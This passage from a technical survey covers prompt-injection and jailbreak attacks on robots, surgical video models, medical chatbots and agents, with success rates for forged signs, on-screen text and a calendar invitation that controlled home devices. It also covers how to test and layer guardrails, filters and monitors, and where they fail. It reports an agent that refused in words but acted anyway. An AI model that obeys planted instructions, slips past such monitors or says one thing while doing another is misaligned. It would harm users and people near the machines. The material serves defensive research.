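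Later work moved from still images to surgical video. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support*, Zhang, Qadir and colleagues (2026) gave four models 100 recorded clips and set them tasks such as spotting bleeding or a sponge left in the patient. They considered an attacker who might have broken into the link between the surgical camera and the model.

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest accuracy, at 80%. This fell to 45% when the attacker altered the typed request, and to 50% when false text stayed on screen throughout the clip. The accuracy of OpenAI's o4-mini-high fell from 65% to 24% when the text stayed on screen. Text that appeared only briefly lowered accuracy less, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's output sometimes included a warning that something in the video did not fit.

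On-screen text made models miss real bleeding and report bleeding that wasn't there. Text denying any bleeding cut the share of bleeds that Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised from 100% to 77%. When the text claimed there was bleeding, Qwen 2.5-VL's accuracy on clips without any fell from 70% to 3%. False alarms like these could lead a surgeon to start ignoring the system.

Zhang and colleagues also asked the models to assess the colour, flow, source and quantity of the blood before giving a verdict. Under attack, these assessments went wrong too. The researchers conclude that the text disrupted the models' perception rather than only overriding their final answer. The evidence may not support that conclusion, since a model could have generated its assessments to match a false statement in the text.

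Medical chatbots may be even easier to mislead. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) ran 216 simulated conversations between patients and commercial models for *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*. Attacks succeeded, meaning the model recommended an unsafe treatment, in 94.4% of the trials with an injection. The rate was 91.7% in the most dangerous scenarios, which included recommending thalidomide during pregnancy. A patient might act on such advice without consulting anyone.

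### Buildings and industrial plant

In August 2025, researchers attacked Google's Gemini-powered assistant through a calendar invitation. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (2025) describes how the attacker planted text in the invitation and sent it to the victim, without needing access to the victim's home, phone or account. When the victim later asked about upcoming events, the assistant read the invitation along with the rest of the calendar.

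The demonstrations included operating connected lights and windows. Another version opened a video call that streamed the victim. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) classifies the video-call version as spyware. It also notes that the attack depends on the user asking about their calendar and does not work every time.

This attack targeted a commercial product and could reach real devices. The assistant's ordinary permissions allowed a calendar entry to control a window.

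None of these demonstrations involved a factory, chemical plant or power grid. Their success rates would not transfer easily to such sites, because industrial controllers usually accept a narrow range of commands and hazardous equipment often has separate protection systems. However, a language model that reads maintenance logs and alarm messages would still receive data and instructions together. If the model could also change settings, an attacker could trigger a change by planting instructions in a log entry, as with the calendar invitation.

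### Which entry points researchers study

Liu and colleagues sorted their 58 attack records and 61 defence records by the part of the system involved. More than half of the attack records (30) date from the first seven and a half months of 2026.

| Part of the system | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras and other sensors | 29 | 20 |
| Actions, code and tools | 29 | 46 |
| Task planning | 17 | 22 |
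| Model, training data and supply chain | 16 | 12 |
| User's instructions | 15 | 8 |
| Internal reasoning | 12 | 10 |
| Signs and other meaningful surroundings | 10 | 5 |
| Networks and outside services | 6 | 2 |
| Execution control and availability | 5 | 18 |
| Record of the world and the robot's position | 4 | 8 |
| Communication between robots | 4 | 4 |
| Memory and retrieved documents | 2 | 2 |

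One record can appear in several rows, and some rows include attacks that reach that part of the system as well as attacks that enter there. For example, RoboPAIR is counted under the user's instructions, task planning and actions, although the attacker enters only through the instructions. The 29 records under actions therefore don't show that half of all attacks begin there.

The attacks also require very different levels of access. Anyone passing a robot could hold up a sign, but corrupting a model's training data requires access to its supply chain. Some attacks on execution control make a robot freeze.

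These counts do not measure risk. Liu and colleagues attribute the large number of attacks on cameras and actions partly to the ease of turning such attacks into benchmarks. Memory, cloud services and communication within fleets may matter more in commercial products than their low counts suggest. The calendar attack, for example, worked through stored information that the assistant retrieved, and the survey has only two records of that kind of attack on robots.

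### From the laboratory to machines in use

At least 12 of the 58 attack records list a test on a real robot, so the problem is not confined to simulators. But in such tests researchers still choose the robot, the task and the attacker's access, and they may leave out protections that a commercial machine would have. Nagaraja and colleagues, for instance, assumed that their target had no safety filters or attack detection. Success rates against a well-defended system could be much lower, although a determined attacker would also adapt.

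The calendar demonstration comes closest to an attack on a deployed system, but the people behind it were researchers, not criminals. None of the success rates above comes from an accident or from a malicious attack on a machine in everyday use, so they cannot show how often such attacks happen or whether anyone has been hurt. A rough estimate of injuries would need four numbers:

injuries per year = attempted attacks per year × share that change the machine's plan × share of changed plans that it carries out × average injuries per plan carried out

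Most of the experiments measure only the second number or something close to it. The drone simulation covers the second and third together, for one model and one pair of roofs. The first and last would have to come from incident reports and studies of specific machines and settings. A delivery robot at walking pace and a car on a motorway could have the same attack success rate and very different injury rates.

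## How should a defence be tested against a determined attacker?

A delivery robot that refused every order would have an attack success rate of zero, and no medicine would ever arrive. To judge a defence, testers therefore have to run the same tasks with and without it, both under attack and in ordinary use. They need several measures:

| Measure | What testers count | For the hospital robot |
|---|---|---|
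| Attack success rate | Attack trials that reach the attacker's goal | Plans that change the destination to Station 103 |
| Task success without attack | Ordinary tasks completed | Packages that reach Station 101 on a normal day |
| Task success under attack | Attacked tasks still completed | Packages that reach Station 101 despite a forged notice |
| False alarm rate | Harmless tasks or inputs that the defence blocks | Genuine orders and notices it rejects |
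| Delay | Run time with the defence, divided by run time without it | Extra time before each movement |
| Physical outcome | Trials that end in the harmful state | Packages left at Station 103 |

Task success under attack needs its own row because a robot that halts in front of the forged notice has foiled the attacker's plan without completing its delivery.

False alarms matter more when attacks are rare. Suppose the robot makes 10,000 deliveries a year and passes a forged notice on five of them, and the defence wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. Staff would see about 100 false alarms and at most five real ones, and might well start overriding every alarm.

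A good score on one measure can hide a bad one on another. In *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested eight defences on software agents running GPT-4o-mini. None combined security, usefulness and speed. One tripled the run time. Another, Progent, cut it to 79% of normal, but mostly by refusing early, and its score on ordinary tasks fell below 0.3 out of 1.

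The choice of test tasks can also hide how much a defence reduces an agent's usefulness. In the five established benchmarks that Wang, Li and colleagues reviewed, the user's instructions specified each task in full, so a defence could do well by ignoring everything else. They judged that 34 of 41 published defences could not handle tasks in which the agent must act on what it finds along the way. A robot that has to read signs performs such tasks routinely.

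An attack success rate also counts every success equally. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested an agent against five attacker goals, ranging from sending a harmless email to deleting the user's files and demanding a ransom. The average success rate was 57%, but as CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* points out, this average does not show which goals the attacker can achieve.

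Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, instead score the harm done by the worst action in each trial from 0 to 10. They simulated a model entirely under the attacker's control, behind a monitor that allows only the actions a task needs. At least one unauthorised action got through in 23.1% of trials, but the average harm score was 0.69 because none of those actions was severe.

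However, their scale rates the tool regardless of what the agent does with it. Writing a false entry in a permitted report scores 3. If the entry records a vessel's pressure as normal when it is dangerously high, 3 is surely too low.

### Harmful sentences, plans and movements

A model can write a harmful sentence without making a plan, and a machine can fail to carry out a harmful plan. Many early robot jailbreaks failed because of coding errors, and *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) also mentions plans that require movements the robot's joints cannot make. When *AGENTSAFE* (2025) tested jailbroken household agents on instructions to harm people, a GPT model rejected about 85% of the instructions at the planning stage and carried out 0.59% of them.

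An order to shut a knife in a microwave contains no threatening words, but carrying it out is dangerous. According to *When Words Are Safe But Actions Kill* (2026), filters built to catch harmful text miss plans like this.

An agent may also refuse in words and act anyway, as BadRobot found, so a tester who read only the reply would record it as safe. *LITMUS* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, therefore scores words and actions separately. It rates a verbal refusal followed by the dangerous action as the more severe of the two possible mismatches.

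How defences compare can depend on which outcome is measured. In *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) used five kinds of jailbreak to give 300 unsafe instructions to a simulated household robot with GPT-4o as its planner. For each guardrail (a checker placed around the model), they measured how often it failed to intervene and how often the hazard occurred.

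Judging a guardrail only by how often it fails to intervene can make it look far worse than it is. RoboGuard, which checks plans against safety rules, failed to intervene in 82% of trials, while EMBGuard, a trained classifier, failed in 38% when it checked the text of the plan. Yet hazards occurred in 24% of trials with RoboGuard and 20% with EMBGuard, compared with 48% with no guardrail.

RoboGuard intervened in 18% of trials, so its interventions could have lowered the hazard rate by at most 18 percentage points, but the rate fell by 24. Perhaps RoboGuard also affected some of the plans it let through, or the runs differed by chance.

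### Fixed test sets and adaptive attackers

The easiest way to test a defence is with a fixed set of known attacks. This gives every defence the same test and shows whether a software update has reintroduced an old vulnerability. But developers can fit a defence to the set, even unintentionally, and a real attacker will not keep using an attack that fails.

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and revises the attack to get past it. Security engineers have assumed such an attacker since the nineteenth century, on the principle that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design.

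In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues defeated 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with attack success rates above 90% against most of them. Most of the developers had reported rates near zero. Nasr and colleagues tested each defence alone, and none of the targets was a robot, so their figures do not predict how a machine with several safeguards would fare. But the results do show that a near-zero success rate on a fixed set of attacks is very weak evidence that a defence will withstand a determined attacker.

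*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) extends the finding to agents that look at web pages and click on them. The study tested 10 defence set-ups on agents that see only screenshots and 11 on agents that also receive the page's code. Adaptive attacks succeeded in an average of 91.87% of cases against the screenshot-only agents and 91.99% against the others. An attack counted as successful only if the agent completed the attacker's final action, such as downloading a file, before the defence raised an alarm.

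Adaptive attacks can also work beyond the cases testers used to develop them. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute used some of a benchmark's office tasks to develop new attacks against an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then tried the attacks on other office tasks. The success rate was 81%, compared with 11% for the strongest existing attack. The new attacks also worked in three other settings, including banking and travel.

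An adaptive test that fails to break a defence shows only that those testers could not break it with that much effort. A useful report therefore states how many people tried, for how long, and what they knew. Reports of successful attacks need the same detail. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts and beat all 13 models at least once. With so many attempts, even a very small chance of success per attempt would probably have produced that result.

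### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in k attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

(1 − p)^k is the probability that every attempt fails. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. At 0.1% per attempt, it is about 10%. An attacker reaches an even chance of success after about 69 attempts at 1% and 693 at 0.1%. Making each attempt ten times less likely to work therefore means the attacker needs roughly ten times as many attempts, which helps only if attempts take significant time, effort or money, or if someone notices them.

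The formula assumes that attempts are independent. If the delivery robot passes the same forged notice 100 times and the model's response varies at random each time, the 63% figure applies. But if 1% of notices always fool the model and the rest never do, repeating a notice doesn't improve the attacker's chances, and the attacker has to try different ones.

In a small test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, Aljumaily and colleagues found that repeated attempts were close to independent. The most effective kind of planted text worked about half the time. From this they calculated that an attacker would have an 86% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts and a 99.6% chance in ten. The chance in ten would be 93.6% if the attacker sent the same text each time.

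In CAISI's test of five attacker goals, making 25 attempts at each goal raised the average success rate only from 57% to 80%. If every attempt at every goal had a 57% chance of success, 25 independent attempts at each would almost certainly have achieved all five. Some goals must therefore have been much harder than others. For example, the average would be 80% if attackers always achieved four of the goals within 25 attempts and never achieved the fifth.

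A defence that enforces fixed rules can impose such a ceiling. Aljumaily and colleagues also ran a 7-billion-parameter model on 13 tasks. When its only protection was a warning in the prompt, the estimated attack success rate rose from 77% after one attempt to 85% after ten. With the monitor that allowed only necessary actions, the rate stayed at 8%. The attack succeeded only on the one task that allowed the attacker's action, and repeating it could not make it succeed on the other 12. The test used fixed attacks, but rewording the text does not weaken the monitor's rules.

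Testers can also count how many attempts an attacker needs, since someone who had to put up hundreds of notices in a hospital corridor, for example, would probably be caught. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public prompt-injection contest, successful teams made an average of 89 submissions before their first success against a text classifier and 506 against a language model acting as a judge. These averages exclude teams that never succeeded, and the numbers varied hugely between teams.

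### The arithmetic of layers

Suppose a text filter and an action check each stop 95% of attacks. If their failures are independent, 5% of attacks pass the filter and 5% of those pass the check, so 0.25% get through. But the attacks that fool the filter may also be the hardest for the check to stop. If the check stops only half of them, 2.5% of all attacks get through, ten times as many.

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two layers that examine the same input:

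share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

p₁ and p₂ are the shares of attacks that each layer misses, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. When ρ is zero, the result is p₁p₂. In the example, both shares are 0.05, and a correlation of about 0.47 raises the result from 0.25% to 2.5%.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested combinations of defences on 560 computer actions that a safety system ought to block. A set of written rules missed 13.4% of them and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. Together they missed 1.3%, almost exactly the rate expected if their misses were independent. Two language-model judges, each missing 10.5%, together missed 5.2%, nearly five times the 1.1% expected under independence. Adding a second judge therefore helps much less than its own score suggests.

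Nobody was adapting attacks to these layers. Yang warns that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that matches none of them. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 52.9% of the dangerous actions in one set covering unfamiliar kinds of work.

False alarms accumulate too, because any one layer can stop a task. Five layers that each wrongly block 1% of tasks would together block almost 5% if their errors were independent. When Alotaibi and Ahmed combined seven safeguards around a small chatbot, the false refusal rate estimated from separate tests of each safeguard was 60%, but the assembled system refused 83% of harmless requests. The separate tests also underestimated how many attacks would get through, so testers need to attack the assembled system as well as its parts.

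### Common causes

Layers of defence often fail together because they share parts or inputs. If the planner and the runtime monitor use the same model, the same wording can mislead both. If they use different models but the same camera image, a forged notice in that image can still reach both. Liu and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a monitor report whether it shares a model family, prompt design or sensor data with the planner.

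Reliability engineers met this problem long before language models. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment in which Knight and Leveson asked programmers to write separate versions of the same program. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because people with similar training make similar mistakes on hard cases. Later researchers found the same with programs written by AI. Combining five of them by majority vote improved reliability by less than half as much as it would have if the programs had failed independently.

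A shared cause sets a limit that further layers cannot overcome. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) illustrates the appeal of layering with safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If ten of them failed independently, they would all fail together only once in ten billion cases. *SAGE* (2026) adds a probability γ that some shared cause disables every layer at once:

probability that all layers miss ≤ γ + ε₁ × ε₂ × … × εₙ

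Each ε is the chance that one layer misses an attack when the shared cause is absent. If γ is 1%, the chance that all ten safeguards miss an attack cannot be guaranteed to be below about 1%, however small the product of the ε values becomes. At that point, the designer would do better to remove the shared cause. For example, the delivery robot's monitor could check the destination against the dispatch system's records instead of the camera image.

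### Random faults and chosen inputs

Functional safety relies heavily on failure rates. If two sensors each fail once in a thousand uses, and their failures are independent, both fail once in a million uses. That calculation works reasonably well for worn parts and loose wires, provided the sensors don't share anything, such as a power supply, that could make both fail at once.

An attacker changes which inputs the machine receives. Suppose one possible notice in a million would send the robot to the wrong ward. In ordinary use, the robot might never encounter such a notice, and its measured failure rate would be very low. But an attacker who finds one can print it and put it on every floor. The measured failure rate depends on how often bad inputs turn up in ordinary use, so it does not show whether an attacker can find one and get it in front of the camera. Adding a second copy of the same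 model would not help, because a notice that fools one is likely to fool the other.

Probability can still be useful in security because, as Littlewood and Strigini (2004) point out in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, the owner of a system does not know who will attack, when, or with what. They suggest measuring the time until the first successful attack of a new kind. After that, attackers may exploit the same hole repeatedly until someone fixes it, so earlier failure rates no longer apply. They also advise choosing each layer of defence to be strongest against the threats most likely to pass the others, which is more useful than aiming for independence alone.

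### Is an unlimited attacker realistic?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers large computing resources because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much computing it would take. This is arguably too harsh a test for a machine in a guarded building. Someone who wants to mislead a hospital robot has to enter the corridor, put up a notice at the right height and hope that nobody removes it. They may get only two or three attempts, and they risk arrest each time. Viewing angle, distance and lighting can also spoil an attack that works on a computer.

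The objection is right about attempts on site, but an attacker may need only one, because they can do most of the work elsewhere. They can buy the same robot, or query the same commercial model, and practise in private. Against GPT-4o, the signs that Burbano and colleagues developed on one set of images worked almost as well on new images. The attackers in the web benchmark had no access to the models' internal workings and at most ten rounds of feedback, but their successful attacks still worked on other agents without changes. CAISI reports that attacks which beat the more robust models in the competition were particularly likely to work on weaker ones.

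Some attacks need little preparation at all, as Samarakoon and colleagues showed when they misled robot-arm planners with printed notes.

A fair test of the hospital robot would probably allow only a handful of attempts in the corridor, but give the testers weeks to prepare with the same model and full knowledge of the defence. Liu and colleagues suggest starting with many trials in simulation, then testing whether the attack still works through a real camera, and finally running trials on a moving robot. For dangerous machines, they recommend low speeds, soft targets, a safety cage and an emergency stop that does not depend on the system under test.

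## Can hostile text be filtered out before the model reads it?

A filter sits between the outside world and the planner. In the hospital robot, it would work on the words the software has read from the forged notice. It could label those words as untrusted but keep them all, block them, delete any instructions in them, or reduce them to a few fixed fields that keep almost none of the original text.

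### Marking untrusted text

The easiest of these defences to add is a label on the untrusted text. *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* (Hines, Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes several ways to apply one. In delimiting, the software puts a symbol before and after the untrusted text, and the system prompt tells the model never to obey instructions between the symbols. In datamarking, the software repeats a special mark throughout the text, so that every part carries the label. Neither method needs retraining or a second model.

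*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a version of this that Google tried on email. The software inserted a mark every eight characters into the sender, subject and body. The marks helped mainly by breaking up the words of the planted instructions, so the labelling may have contributed little. Gemini's email summaries stayed mostly as good as before. A robot that has to read a drug name or a room number exactly might do worse with broken-up text.

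*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested delimiting against jailbreaks. This is a harder test than the method was designed for, because the user's whole message is the attack. On a small Qwen model, delimiting cut the attack success rate from 34.0% to 20.3% on a fixed set of prompts, and from 74.3% to 56.7% when the attacker had ten attempts at each goal. The model also refused slightly more harmless requests, 12.4% compared with 9.6%. Marking text this way has such small drawbacks that it is probably worth doing, but it leaves most of the risk in place.

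### Classifiers that flag injections

A classifier is a model, usually a small one, trained on examples of hostile and harmless text. It gives each new text a score, and the software blocks any text that scores above a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but also causes more false alarms, so a fair comparison of classifiers uses the same false alarm rate for each.

In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) compared 15 classifiers this way on three benchmarks. AgentDojo simulates an assistant that handles office work, travel, banking and messages. τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. BIPIA plants attacks in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. To collect harmless text, Liu ran the correct sequence of tool calls for each AgentDojo and τ-bench task, without an attacker or a language model, and recorded what the tools returned.

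The table's first two columns of figures use each classifier's default threshold. The last three give the share of attacks caught when the threshold is set to allow 1% false alarms.

| Classifier | Harmless AgentDojo results flagged | AgentDojo tasks blocked | Caught on AgentDojo | Caught on τ-bench | Caught on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.0% | 82.2% | 100.0% | 37.7% |
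| Wolf Defender | 0.9% | 3.1% | 73.8% | 90.8% | 3.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 0.6% | 2.1% | 69.4% | 57.9% | 10.4% |
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 59.8% | 2.1% | 52.7% | 95.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 69.1% | 0.5% | 10.1% | 0.7% |

A developer who chose a detector by its BIPIA score would have picked PIGuard, which detected almost no attacks on AgentDojo. At its default threshold, it also flagged a bank's message confirming a password change. One task can involve several tool results, so flagging 29.5% of the results blocked 59.8% of the tasks.

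Liu traces the difference to training data. PIGuard's training set included 1,116 BIPIA inputs. It also contained 53 of the 62 attack texts that Liu planted in τ-bench, but only as short prompts. PIGuard caught 52.1% of the τ-bench results that contained one of these 53 attacks and 55.8% of those that contained one of the other nine, so training on the attack texts did not help it detect them in τ-bench. Horizon-Labs's training data did not overlap with any of the benchmarks, but its developers had trained it on the kind of text that agents receive.

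A classifier trained on emails may therefore not work on signs. A hospital would need to test it on text from the robot's cameras. The attacks in Liu's tests were also all fixed in advance, so an adaptive attacker would get more through.

Filters can also flag harmless text that resembles an attack. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested a classifier with an F1 score above 0.98. (F1 combines missed attacks and false alarms into one number, and 1 is perfect.) It still flagged about a third of a set of harmless texts on security-related subjects. For three classifiers that the researchers trained themselves, no threshold kept F1 at 0.95 or more with false alarms at 10% or less. They chose these texts to be difficult, so the rate in ordinary use should be lower. But hospital walls have a lot of text that tells people what to do, and a classifier could easily mistake it for an attack.

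Some attacks contain nothing unusual to detect. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian tested two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard on 8,400 emails, in pairs that differed in one clause. In the hostile version, that clause claimed some authority. The older classifier scored a hostile email higher than a harmless one 43% of the time, and the newer one did so 59% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A forged notice that Station 101 has closed is an attack of this sort. Better training may not help a classifier catch it, because a genuine notice could have exactly the same wording.

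### One attack in 100,000

Even an excellent classifier produces mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. Suppose that one input in 100,000 is hostile, and that a classifier catches 99% of hostile inputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. A million inputs then contain 10 attacks:

attacks caught = 10 × 0.99 = 9.9

false alarms = 999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000

Only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. If the hospital robot reads 1,000 pieces of text a day, staff will see about ten false alarms every day and a real attack about once every 100 days. Catching 100% of attacks instead of 99% would barely change that ratio. For half of the alarms to be real, the false alarm rate would have to fall a thousandfold, to about 0.001%.

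It is hard even to show that a classifier is that good. The smaller version of Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on the 1,872 harmless tool results from AgentDojo and τ-bench, but at 95% confidence its true rate could still be as high as about 0.16%, or 1,600 false alarms in a million harmless inputs. Confirming a rate of 0.001% or lower would take about 300,000 harmless examples with no false alarms.

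The one-in-100,000 figure is only an illustration, and how much a false alarm matters depends on what the robot does next. Ignoring an irrelevant poster does no harm, but a robot that stops and waits for help ten times a day will soon annoy its users.

### Deleting the instructions

Blocking a whole message also throws away its useful parts. A more precise filter removes the planted instruction and passes on the rest, but Wang, Li and colleagues found that only six of the 41 published defences they reviewed could act on a particular passage or word.

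*CommandSans* (2025) describes a filter that classifies each token separately and deletes any instruction addressed to an AI system, whether or not it is hostile. On AgentDojo, the filter cut the attack success rate from 34% to 3% without making the agent less useful.

*PISanitizer* (2025) reports a similar reduction on the same benchmark, from 48% to 3% with GPT-4o as the agent, but the filter also lowered the agent's task score from 0.82 to 0.71 when there was no attack. In 11 of the 13 cases where the filter hurt performance, the task depended on a harmless instruction in the data. Under attack, the filter raised the score from 0.40 to 0.67. These figures imply that the filter increases the average score only if attackers target more than about 29% of tasks. An operator might still want it at much lower attack rates, because preventing one serious accident could justify many failed tasks.

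Another method is to have a language model copy out the text without the planted instructions. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) found that early versions of such a model sometimes invented an ending after deleting an attack. An invented line on a medicine label could be more dangerous than a missing one. The researchers reduced the problem by including training examples that break off abruptly, so that the model learned to stop there too.

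Deletion rules also need to suit the kind of text. The filter in *VIGIL* (2026) cleans up descriptions of software tools, and its rules delete any sentence that contains a word such as "must" or "never". That may be reasonable for a tool description, which only has to state what the tool does, but the same rules would delete most of the safety notices from text read off a hospital wall.

### Text that a camera sees

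Before a filter can remove a sign's words from a camera image, software has to find them. Optical character recognition (OCR) software locates the regions that contain text, and the filter can then paint over them.

Samarakoon and colleagues tried this masking on the robot-arm planners they had misled with printed notes. They also tested a warning in the prompt to ignore text in the scene, and a two-stage check. For the check, the same model receives the image, the order and the proposed plan in a fresh call, and corrects the plan if it does not follow the order. The table gives the attack success rate in 1,800 trials per model for each defence.

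| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning in the prompt | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Two-stage check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Masking | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The averages for the warning don't show that, with one version of the operator's command, two of the notes still misled GPT-4o every time. In the two-stage check, the second call sees the same note as the first, so it can be misled too.

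Masking stopped every attack, and none of the defences made the planners perform worse. But the task, putting plastic fruit in coloured baskets, required no reading. Samarakoon and colleagues warn that masking could do harm when a robot has to identify warehouse shelves, food packaging or medicines by their labels.

The main dilemma for machines that work among people is that masking all text to block hostile instructions also hides information they need. A car that masks all text misses speed limit and diversion signs. A pharmacy robot may be unable to tell two similar boxes apart, a cleaning robot could miss a warning on a chemical store, and the hospital robot might not find Station 101 by the sign on its door.

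Selective masking tries to remove only the dangerous text. *Devil in the Lens* (2026) tests it on vision-language models for smart glasses, which might help a blind person find an exit or avoid stairs. OCR software extracts each piece of text, and a small language model scores how likely it is to be a hostile instruction. The filter blurs any text that scores above 0.7. In one task, planted text was meant to make the model report that there were no stairs ahead. The filter cut this attack's success rate from 61.5% to 11.5% on GPT-4o, and from 100% to 15.3% on the largest Qwen model.

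The researchers expect the filter to have little effect on normal use, but they did not measure how often it blurs a sign the wearer needs. It looks for instructions, so it would probably miss a false statement, such as a notice that a station has closed. With the filter in place, 11.5% of attacks still succeed, which is alarming for someone at the top of a staircase.

### A firewall for robots

Speech usually reaches a planner through speech-recognition software, so the same filters can examine the transcript. *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots* (2026) passes transcripts to the model in a log that tags each speaker, for example as unknown or as a verified operator. These tags help only if the system identifies speakers by something other than what they say.

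*RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) presents a two-stage firewall for text from cameras and microphones and tests it on a simulated wheeled robot. In the first stage, fixed rules look for suspicious words and formatting. Text that triggers no rule goes straight to the planner. The rules immediately block any message that names both of the robot's destinations. Other suspicious text goes to a small language model, which classifies it as safe or malicious. If this second stage fails for any reason, the firewall blocks the message.

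Without the firewall, attacks succeeded in an average of 83.5% of runs across five models. With it, none of the known attacks succeeded, and it blocked none of 20 harmless commands. With so few harmless commands tested, the actual false alarm rate could be as high as 14%. Each of those commands also named only one destination. In the hospital, the two-destination rule would block the forged notice, but it would also block every genuine diversion from one station to another.

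Dorzhiev then tried 19 reworded attacks 30 times each. Of the 570 attempts, 58 (10.2%) succeeded, but all 58 came from two of the attacks, which worked 30 and 28 times out of 30. The average therefore understates the risk from someone who has found one of these wordings. Both attacks passed the first stage without triggering a rule, so the language model in the second stage never received them.

Bayoumi and colleagues found the same weakness with chatbots. In their first design, a classifier decided which prompts needed further protection. This can save time, but later defences cannot stop an attack that the classifier misses. It cleared 116 of 300 harmful prompts, and these accounted for 73% of all successful attacks. The researchers removed the classifier and protected every prompt, accepting the added overhead for harmless requests.

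### Combining a filter with memory and a distance check

*SafeEmbodAI* (Zhang, Braunl and colleagues, 2024) combined a prompt-based defence with two other safeguards. The study used GPT-4o to control a simulated robot that had to find a red can in a room while an attacker added misleading text to its instructions.

The first part of SafeEmbodAI, secure prompting, warns the model that an instruction may come from an attacker and tells it to put its original task first. The second, state management, stores the previous commands and their results and shows them to the model at the next step. Without this record, the model would not know that it had just seen the can, and an attacker could more easily send it the wrong way. The third is a validation rule for moves in a straight line. Before a move of length d, the software checks the distance l(θ) that the laser scanner measures in each direction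 θ within an angle r of the robot's heading:

l(θ) − |d| ≥ s for every θ from −r to r

Here, s is the clearance the robot must keep. If the nearest obstacle is 1.2 metres away and s is 0.3 metres, a one-metre move would leave only 0.2 metres, so the software rejects it. It then prompts the model for another command, and stops retrying after three more failures.

The researchers gave each run a score of 1 if the robot reached the can, partial credit if it explored safely, and less if it ended in a collision. In rooms with both fixed and moving obstacles, SafeEmbodAI raised the average score under attack from 0.12 to 0.44, which they describe as a 267% improvement. But it also raised the score without an attack by about the same amount, from 0.30 to 0.64, so much of the gain may come from better navigation rather than resistance to the attack. When all the obstacles were moving, the score under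 attack rose only from 0.25 to 0.32.

The model reported an attack in 32–53% of steps with SafeEmbodAI, depending on the room, and in 0–19% without it. These percentages are of all steps, including some with no attack, so they are not an exact measure of how many attacks the model missed.

A distance check like this one is valuable because an attacker cannot change its result with clever wording. Huang and colleagues point out that an order to move forward may be safe in open space but disastrous near a cliff, and a filter that processes only the text cannot distinguish the two cases. But the distance check covers only collisions, so it would not stop the trip to Station 103.

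### Fixed fields instead of free text

A stricter design never shows the planner the words on a sign. Instead, a separate reader with no control over the robot uses the sign to fill in a form with fixed fields, called a schema. For the hospital robot, the form might have one field for the type of sign (closure, hazard, room label or lift) and one for the place. Ordinary software rejects any value that is not on an approved list, and the planner receives only the completed form.

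Four types of sign and 50 places allow at most 200 possible messages. An attacker can only choose one of these, and an engineer can decide in advance how the robot should respond to each. The fields must not allow free text, though. A free-text field for the reason behind a closure, for example, would let the attacker write arbitrary instructions again.

This design avoids the dilemma of masking when the useful text comes from a known list, such as standard road signs, room numbers or the drug names in a pharmacy's catalogue. The machine can still use these words, and any instruction written around them never reaches the planner. The reader might misread a sign or be misled by it, but it can pass on only an approved value.

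Relying on fixed fields and lists makes the robot less flexible. A handwritten note saying that the floor is wet beyond the chapel and that visitors should use the ramp may not fit any field, in which case the robot has to ignore it or ask a person. Someone also has to update the lists whenever the building changes. This may be acceptable for a robot that makes a few kinds of delivery, but a household robot that has to follow recipes and family notes would be much less useful.

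A valid form can still contain false information. The robot in Dorzhiev's simulation received no free text from its laser scanner, only a standard description of whether each of eight directions was clear or blocked, but false scanner readings produced the attacker's intended movement in all 90 runs. In 30 of these, the readings showed the way ahead as clear and the other seven directions as blocked, and the robot stopped. The attacker needed access to the robot's internal network, and with that access could also have sent commands directly to the motors. However, an attacker could forge a closure notice without such access, and the notice would still produce a valid form.

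### What a filter is good for

Filters can remove common attacks with little computation, especially attacks that reuse familiar wording. Some of the classifiers Liu tested have fewer than 100 million parameters and could probably run on the robot itself. Liu recommends using filters alongside defences that restrict the whole system.

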